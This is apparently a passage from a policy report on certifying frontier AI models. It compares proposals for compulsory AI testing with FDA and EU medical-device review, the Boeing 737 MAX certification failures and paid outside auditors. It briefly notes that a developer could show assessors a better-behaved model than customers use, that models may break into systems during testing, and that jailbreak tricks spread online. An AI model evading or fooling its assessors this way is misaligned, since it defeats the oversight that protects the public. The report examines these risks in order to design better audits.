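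Amodei proposes that frontier models undergo compulsory testing and auditing, and that the government block or reverse a release if a model fails to meet high safety standards. His template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. The proposal is close to the government certificate in the tiered design, except that the tier depends on capability instead of use.

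Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold as the EU's. The tests would cover biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, the focus of the June order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

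Two days after the essay appeared, the government blocked Anthropic's models. The company had asked for the government to have a power like this, but with independent tests and a law to go with it.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out in November and outlines legislation with five elements:

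- risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- limits on how quickly AI can build better AI
- government powers over the pace of frontier development

Under this plan, the government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

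The November plan addresses a weakness in the aviation comparison. An aircraft in a hangar endangers few people, so a regulator can concentrate on checking it before it carries passengers. A model can speed up research or break into other systems while its developer is still testing it, so a certificate that applies only at release would come too late. A regulator also could not "reverse" the release of a model whose files anyone can download, because people would keep their copies.

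The comparison also makes safety standards look easier to set than they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law could require "high standards of safety", but the authority would still have to choose the tests and decide which scores are too dangerous. It could begin with areas such as hacking, where a test can show whether a model broke into a system, and add others as the methods improve.

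### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs smaller rivals cannot afford. Axios had predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Few others took up the plan, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

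The charge is partly valid for compulsory testing. If testing and auditing a model costs $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue, while a start-up with $100 million spends 10%. A threshold based on computing power protects start-ups that build on other companies' models. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller developers unless lawmakers raise it or add a revenue test, as Illinois did.

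The objection is less convincing against the waiting period. A rule that makes a developer wait before using a much stronger model most disadvantages the company with the strongest models, and gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's models were the strongest or close to it in 2026, so this part of the plan would probably work against its commercial interest.

Amodei has answered the charge of regulatory capture mainly by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. He writes that the company has argued for regulation even when this brought such accusations, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, so it will not persuade many sceptics. A better reply is that a self-interested company can still propose a good rule, and Congress can change the parts that favour large firms, for example by paying for small developers'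 tests.

The groups that wrote to Trump in September warned that an informal framework shared only with the largest AI companies could also enable regulatory capture. Those companies know what officials look for and can talk to them before a launch, while a new developer may have to guess whether its model is covered. A statute with published criteria would cost small developers money, but they could read the rules and argue against them before Congress voted.

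## Medical devices

Amodei wants a public agency to check frontier models before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Medical devices are a closer comparison, because the United States and the European Union check many of the same products in different ways. In the US, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell a device. In the EU, the company hires a notified body, which examines the device and issues the certificate. Some of these devices use AI, and the FDA's list of authorised AI devices goes back to 1995.

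### Four routes onto the American market

A 1976 law gave the FDA its main authority over devices, as Sorenson (2014) explains. The agency puts each type of device into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) or class III (high). Companies in all three classes must register, follow quality management rules and report harmful incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). What they must do before sale depends on the class and on whether a similar product is already on the market:

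| Route | Typical use | What the company must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, and some in class II | Nothing |
| 510(k) clearance | Most class II devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo review | New types of device with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, given suitable controls |
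| Premarket approval | Class III devices, such as pacemakers | Evidence, normally clinical, that the device is safe and effective |

Nobody outside the company examines an exempt device before sale, and there is no audit to publish, so the lowest American tier is less strict than the low-risk half of the tiered design for AI. Even the general duties don't apply to some health software, because Congress has excluded it from the definition of a device. The exclusions cover software for hospital administration, wellness apps and some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can review the basis for the advice.

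In a 510(k) review, FDA reviewers compare the new device with an older one, the "predicate", on intended use, technology and test performance. A device with no predicate can go through De Novo review, which creates a new device type that companies can cite for later products. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 40 De Novo grants for AI devices. Companies later obtained 181 clearances under device types created by 22 of those grants.

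Comparing each new device with an earlier one saves work, but small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose the first program of its kind finds 92% of tumours, and the FDA accepts a rival that finds 91% as equivalent. The next company compares its program with the rival's and finds 90%. After five such steps, the newest program finds 87%, although each drop was only one percentage point. The FDA can prevent this by setting requirements for a whole device type. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that gaps in evidence can also pass from older devices to newer ones, because many of the older devices never had thorough clinical testing.

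### Four classes and a private certifier in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer of a typical class I device declares conformity itself. For the other classes, the manufacturer hires a notified body, which audits the company's quality management system and examines its technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. The body examines the documentation for a sample of products for most class IIa and IIb devices, and for every product in class III. The certificate it issues lasts up to five years. For certain implants and other very risky devices, the notified body must first consult an expert panel, but it can depart from the panel's advice if it explains why.

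Companies pay for the check in both systems, in the US through user fees. An American company can't take its fee to a more lenient agency, but the fee programme puts a different pressure on the FDA by setting goals for how fast it must work. The FDA missed its goal for total time to decision on 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out what European certifiers approved and on what evidence. *Europeans are left to their own devices*, a BMJ article, reported that before the current regulation, Britain's device regulator did not know exactly which class III devices were cleared for use in the country. For *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) could not get the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they had to rely on assessments that Austrian officials had made to decide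 whether to pay for the devices.

### One mammogram program in both systems

Suppose a company makes a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and gives each a cancer score, while a radiologist still reads every image. The FDA put this type of software in class II in 2018 after a De Novo review, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, so the company can use the 510(k) route. It chooses a cleared program as the predicate, tests its own program on mammograms with confirmed diagnoses, and sends the results to the FDA. The agency can put the application on hold and ask for more information. If it accepts the comparison with the predicate, it clears the program and publishes a summary.

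In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A missed tumour can kill, but a company selling software that looks for tumours in scans would probably argue for IIa or IIb because a radiologist also reads the image. The notified body checks the company's choice of class, audits the company, examines the clinical evidence and issues the certificate. From August 2028, the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Only makers of implants and class III devices have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence, so a European hospital may learn less about the software than an American hospital would.

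Harrison.ai, which makes software that reads medical images, asked the FDA to exempt four types of these programs from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. Under the exemption, manufacturers would have judged the risk of each new product themselves and chosen a plan for monitoring it after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency's news page, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a further notice on the exemption in September.

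The FDA looked at every 510(k) submission it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection. It had put all of them on hold at some stage, in each case partly because of the company's test methods or results, even though many of the companies had already won clearance for similar software. Some of the holds may have been resolved with only a clearer explanation, but this is still decent evidence that outside reviewers find gaps that experienced developers leave.

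The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice if a program went wrong. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a false alarm from a cancer without a biopsy. Vietnam regulates systems more lightly when a human reviews their output, which assumes that the reviewer can recognise a mistake.

### Advance approval for updates

After the FDA authorises a device, a significant change normally needs a new application. That suits a hip implant better than software that its developer retrains every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution called a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The company includes the plan in its application, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, provided the device remains safe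 and effective.

The maker of the mammogram program might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of the 500 tumours in a test set, with no more false alarms than the version the FDA cleared. A version that met both requirements could go straight to hospitals. A version for lung scans would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

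The government therefore approves the rules for an update, and the company decides whether a particular update meets them. This is close to the AI Act's treatment of planned changes, and it shares the weakness that the company runs the tests. If a company keeps adjusting its program against the same 500 tumours, the program may do well on those tumours but worse on new patients, so under a careful plan the company would test each update on new cases. It would also compare each version with the one the FDA examined, because comparing it only with the last update would allow the slow decline described above.

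In June 2026 the FDA published a formal classification for a type of imaging software that has a plan describing future changes in advance. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer often can't list in advance what the next version will be able to do.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. The fraud came to light in 2010 (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). PIP had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected the implants or the business records, which might have shown what kind of silicone PIP was buying.

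Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV. On 16 February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body's role is to protect the end users of medical devices, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

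The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages from a certifier, and national courts had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had heard PIP cases had found no liability.

A public agency that relied on documents and announced visits could have missed the same fraud, so the case is better evidence against checking a company's paperwork without checking its products than against using private certifiers. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving the assessor a better-behaved model than the one its customers use.

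### A stricter law and a queue

The PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). The new regulation passed in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers every year, visit them unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples. The regulation also requires more clinical evidence. Authorities supervise notified bodies more closely, and every body had to reapply for designation.

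The reform left fewer notified bodies with more work, because devices already on sale also needed new certificates. Many old certificates would have run out by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, because the notified bodies could not have handled the applications in time. The extension reduced the risk that hospitals would lose devices nobody had found fault with, but it also means that patients may receive devices for years that no one has checked against the stricter rules.

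It is hard to tell whether the reform is worth its cost, because nobody knows how many people faulty devices kill. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (2026) cites 184 deaths reported in Germany from 2005 to 2015 in connection with device incidents, or about 17 a year. By one Australian estimate, authorities hear of only about 0.5% of device problems. If that were true of deaths in Germany, the real number could exceed 3,000 a year. According to the study, this is too high, since people report deaths more often than other incidents.

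### Safety alerts under the two systems

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) examined whether devices that reached the European market first had more safety problems later. They studied 309 new devices certified in Europe between 2005 and 2010, of which 245 were cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

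| Where companies first got approval | Devices | Devices with an alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, devices approved first in Europe had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of devices approved first in the United States (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide partly because only 11 devices in the American group had problems. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

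Companies choose where to launch, which makes the result difficult to interpret. A company with an immature product had good reason to start in Europe, where approval was easier. By the time it applied in the US, it might have fixed faults that came to light in European patients. Europe-first devices would then have more alerts even if notified bodies reviewed devices as well as the FDA did. Adjusting for company size doesn't remove this problem, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to do harm.

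Europe and the US also required different evidence. A device could be sold in Europe if it worked as intended and was likely to be safe, whereas to sell a high-risk device in the US, a manufacturer had to show reasonable safety and effectiveness in clinical trials. The study therefore compares two standards of evidence at least as much as public and private examiners. Notified bodies might have stopped more faulty devices if the law had made them ask for the same trials.

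The American approach delayed access to some devices that could have helped patients. Among devices approved in both the EU and the US, US approval came a median of one month later if the company used a 510(k) but 36.3 months later if it needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Hwang told TCTMD that patients may have lost less than the delay suggests, because European doctors hardly use such devices before trial results appear.

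By contrast, MedTech Europe's industry analysis, *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), reports identical numbers of serious recalls in Europe and the US. This is weak evidence of equal safety, because recall counts also depend on how many devices are in use and how well authorities record problems. European records were poor. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, describes a study in which researchers asked manufacturers for data on 192 devices that had been the subject of British alerts. Only four manufacturers supplied it.

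Recall rates can also mislead because the most dangerous products get the strictest review. Dubin, Simon and colleagues studied 28,556 American devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021) and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of those with 510(k) clearance. That difference doesn't mean that requiring more evidence makes a pacemaker less safe. Hwang and colleagues' result counts in favour of the American system as it then was, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from having a public agency make the decision.

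### Private reviewers for the FDA

The US also uses private reviewers for some devices, but the FDA makes the final decision. The agency started the programme as a pilot in 1996, and Congress expanded it and made it permanent the next year. Only class I and II devices qualify. A 2017 law required the FDA to publish the factors it uses to decide which types are eligible, including whether a device is a permanent implant or keeps someone alive (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, 2025). Reviewers must be independent of manufacturers and suppliers, and may not design, make, promote or sell devices (FDAnews, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program*).

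Manufacturers can submit a 510(k) to a private reviewer or directly to the FDA. A private reviewer examines the submission, asks for any missing material and sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA checks the file, can demand more information, and has 30 days to decide, not counting time on hold. This process is close to the high-risk half of the tiered design for AI, but the US uses it for low- or moderate-risk devices.

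FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives the results for files that reviewers submitted between October 2022 and March 2026. Of these files, 233 had reached an end by then. The reviewers had recommended clearance for every one:

| What happened after the recommendation | Files |
|---|---|
| FDA cleared the device | 203 |
| FDA refused clearance | 9 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or closed in another way | 21 |

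The private reviewers' perfect record of favourable recommendations does not necessarily mean they are lenient, because they work with applicants to fix problems before sending a file, and some weak applications probably never reach the FDA. The FDA's nine refusals, about 4% of the cases it decided, are more informative because each rejected a device that a private reviewer had been ready to clear. The FDA also asked for more information 64 times. A notified body in Europe that was ready to clear a device would have issued the certificate itself, so a separate public decision seems to add something even for simple devices. Measuring the reviewers' leniency would require comparing these refusals with the FDA's refusals of similar files that it reviewed alone.

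Few companies use the programme. The FDA accepted 67 files from private reviewers in fiscal 2025 and 43 in the first half of fiscal 2026. *FDA 510(k) Clearances* (2026), an unofficial tally of FDA records, counts 2,749 clearances in ten months of 2026, so the private route accounts for roughly 2% or 3% of the total. The FDA's report lists nine organisations, but two of them handled about 96% of the files.

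Citeline's *FDA Reattempts Guidance On Third-Party 510(k) Review Program* called the programme's performance lacklustre. *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018* (McCarty, 2022) found that the programme had done little to reduce the FDA's workload.

Private review was supposed to attract manufacturers by being faster. Files from fiscal 2025 took an average of 141 days from the day the private reviewer received them to the FDA's decision, compared with 151 days for all 510(k) clearances in the 2026 tally. The two figures cover different devices and periods, but with a difference of only 10 days, a manufacturer might see little reason to use a private reviewer.

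The numbers are low even though many AI products are eligible. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, of which 437 qualified for private review. Companies had recalled 5.5% of the eligible devices and 4.1% of the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, recalls were less common among the eligible devices, but the result was too uncertain to show a difference either way. Little can be learned about private reviewers from these figures, because most companies with eligible devices go straight to the FDA.

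### How AI devices have performed

Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three quarters were in radiology. The 510(k) route accounted for 96.2% of the total, and the rest were 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. A new version of a product can have its own entry, so the number of distinct devices is closer to 1,200. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI as of June 2026. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices.

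These figures show that a public agency can make hundreds of decisions about AI a year, but not that it demanded much evidence. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found reports of clinical studies for half of the devices at the time of authorisation. For a quarter, the documents stated that none had been done. Only 2% of the clinical studies were randomised trials, and fewer than a third gave results by sex. Not every product needs a trial, since many only sharpen an image or sit inside an ordinary scanner, but the lack of one is much harder to justify for a program that helps decide who gets a biopsy.

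*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of those recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that the FDA's review missed some faults that ordinary use soon exposed.

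Lee and colleagues estimated that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that reported it. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 43 of their 903 devices. They saw a similar gap at first, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

Differences in the type of product may explain much of that gap. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, a typical device had an estimated 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though the ranges were wide and overlapped. More testing before sale probably helps, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

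Some failures also never appear as recalls. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A program that misses slightly more tumours in one group of women may never prompt a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require testing on new patients before clearance, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The second option would let hospitals start using a program sooner and give the FDA a fixed date for examining how it had performed.

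## Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for AI regulation, relies on manufacturers' own employees to do much of its checking. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led to several official investigations of how well this arrangement works.

### Three approvals

FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out the process for a new type of aircraft:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned aircraft and applies for approval.
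2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. It can add special conditions for new features, grant exemptions, or accept a different solution that is equally safe.
3. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which state the tests, analyses or simulations that will show compliance with each rule. The FAA checks that these methods are sound.
4. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The FAA inspects the prototypes, authorises the official flight tests and oversees them.
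5. If the design meets every requirement, the FAA issues a type certificate.

The type certificate covers only the design. To build copies, the company also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA audits its quality system. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

Agreeing before testing on what evidence is required is a useful safeguard, because a developer that chooses its tests after seeing the results can pick the favorable ones.

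### Why Boeing employees act for the FAA

American regulators have let private individuals make some findings for them since the first half of the twentieth century, and the FAA created its current programme for delegating this work to companies in 2005. Guzzetti (2011), writing for the Transportation Department's inspector general, explained that FAA staff cannot oversee every part of aviation. At one manufacturer, people acting for the agency made about 90% of the decisions on whether designs met the rules.

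Staffing figures show how much the FAA depends on this help. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of aircraft. The review team, which included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, noted that most countries' authorities delegate in a similar way, partly to draw on the industry's expertise.

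Boeing's "authorised representatives" work for the firm whose designs they judge, whereas a European notified body is at least a separate company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

### The software behind the crashes

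The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

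The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed all 189 people on board, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed all 157. In both accidents, a sensor wrongly indicated that the angle of attack was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. During flight tests in 2016, it extended the software to low speeds and made it more powerful, but the safety documents it gave the FAA did not reflect the change.

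The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. According to The Columbian's account of the inspector general's timeline, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. The international review team put the initial share at about 40%. The FAA at first kept the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The engineer who recommended delegating it did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

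### What the FAA did not learn

Boeing had several warnings that it did not pass on:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic".
- In 2016, a revised hazard assessment also concluded that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four.
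- Another internal analysis found that a sensor failure could be catastrophic, but judged it too unlikely to matter.
- An authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the FAA.

In 2013, Boeing also decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system, partly to avoid closer scrutiny during certification and extra pilot training. An authorised representative agreed with the decision. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some of these omissions did not break FAA rules.

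Communication within the FAA was also poor. Its test pilots knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but its safety engineers did not. An FAA official let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because the official believed it was still the original, weaker version.

The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance that allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and could move more than twice as far in ten. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance, which was written for test pilots who know what fault to expect. Airline pilots in a NASA study took much longer, even when they expected the event.

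Boeing's probability calculation was also questionable. The rules limited the probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure to one in 10 million. Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one in 1,000 chance that the plane would be in certain flight conditions, so the system itself could meet the target with a failure probability of one in 10,000. The review team considered this a non-standard use of the one in 1,000 figure, which FAA guidance provides for choosing flight tests.

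### A new function on an old certificate

The FAA treated the MAX as a derivative of the 737 it had certified in 1967, so Boeing needed an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Under the "Changed Product Rule", a manufacturer need only show that the changed parts of a design, and any parts the changes affect, meet the applicable rules.

MCAS was new to the 737 and did not affect the existing angle-of-attack sensors, but a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that assessments cover the areas "affecting a change" as well as those the change affects.

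An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer gives a certified model the ability to send emails. The model hasn't changed and the email software may work perfectly, so a check of the new software alone might find nothing wrong. But an error that used to produce a bad draft could now send confidential files to a stranger.

### What the investigators concluded

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It blamed weak guidance on adding new technology to old designs, poor communication, and a structure that did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The international review team likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but it questioned whether the MAX met some other requirements.

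The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It accused the FAA of "regulatory capture" and excessive delegation, and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The review team thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays closely involved, and that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

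The evidence suggests that the FAA could have reviewed all 91 plans itself and still missed the danger, because the documents it received did not describe MCAS properly. It needed its own engineers to examine new safety-critical features, and it needed to hear from the people inside Boeing who had doubts. Boeing's procedures made that harder by requiring representatives to try to settle problems internally before involving FAA experts.

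### The reform law and Boeing's powers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features of airliners, it must now check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve new members of a manufacturer's delegated unit.

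The law did not end delegation, and the FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's powers. It did take away the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for two aircraft families, and later returned it:

| Date | Who issues the certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX after the crashes |
| 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787 because of production problems |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks for some planes of both families |
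| July 2026 | Boeing resumes for all planes of both families |

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a new MAX 9 in mid-air, and the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026).

The FAA (2026) justified restoring Boeing's authority by saying that production quality findings had been comparable in the weeks when Boeing checked planes and the weeks when the FAA did. Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both checked planes from the same factories. However, the announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were. The inspector general had urged the FAA to set "specific and measurable criteria" before returning delegated powers, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

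The test also provides little evidence about the kind of failure that caused the crashes, because an airworthiness check compares a plane with its approved design, and MCAS was part of that design. The smaller MAX 7, which the FAA approved in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, provides better evidence. The FAA (2026) reported that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. But the Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open.

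### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation certification has helped produce a very good safety record. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But certification depends on stable designs, settled ways of measuring failure and shared accident data, and AI is weaker on all three.

The 737's basic architecture has changed little since 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, an average of about one every four years. Certifying the MAX took nearly five years. A process that slow would be useless for AI models that developers replace within months. A regulator could still certify a fixed version of a model and define which changes need a new review, as the FDA does for some medical software. These changes would have to include new tools and new uses as well as retraining.

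Aviation's failure measures are harder to copy for AI. Aircraft engineers can estimate very small risks by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent sensors each give a false reading on one flight in 10,000, both will do so on the same flight about once in 100 million flights. Nobody can divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates. A second copy of the same model is a poor backup, because it will tend to make the same mistakes.

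The alternative is to test the whole model. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10 million uses, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure. It might be possible to run that many, but the trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to make the model misbehave. A trick that works once can spread online and quickly make a rare failure common. Regulators could set failure limits for narrow tasks with clear right answers, but a single failure rate for a general-purpose model would mean little.

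Aviation also has trouble checking assumptions about people. The safety case for MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, depended on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond if it malfunctioned. Many AI rules similarly assume that a human reviewer will catch a system's mistakes. Regulators could have that assumption tested now. For a hiring system, for example, testers could plant errors in a recruiter's normal workload and count how many the recruiter notices.

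Accident data would be the easiest of the three to build. Unlike a hiring tool's wrong rejections, a plane crash is hard to hide, and official investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders. Governments could require AI developers to keep records like those in Malta's forensic node, report serious incidents and near misses, and give independent investigators access to both the records and the reports.

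A regulator also has to act on the data. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the MAX's flight manual but let the plane keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China, the EU and Canada had done so. An AI authority should therefore decide in advance what kinds of incident would take a model out of service while investigators look for the cause.

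## Company accounts, factories, hospitals and appliances

Unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, outside auditors are not employees of the company they check, but that company usually chooses and pays them. Other industries have used this arrangement for decades, so they offer much more evidence about it than is yet available from AI audits. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where researchers changed how factories got their auditors, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

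### Company accounts after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of publicly traded companies under a new overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the board as a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines.

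The board supervises auditors and does not approve any company's accounts. After the reform, companies still hired their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2003 the commission restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Auditors therefore had more to fear from approving bad accounts and less consulting income to protect, but they could still lose the audit by being strict.

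Credit ratings give some idea of how much it matters who pays the rater. Companies that sell bonds often pay the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

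In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of complex securities backed by debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Both results fit the idea that fees distort judgement. However, nobody in these studies changed who paid, so other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the results.

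### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, concluded that government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each time. They measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases and send a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

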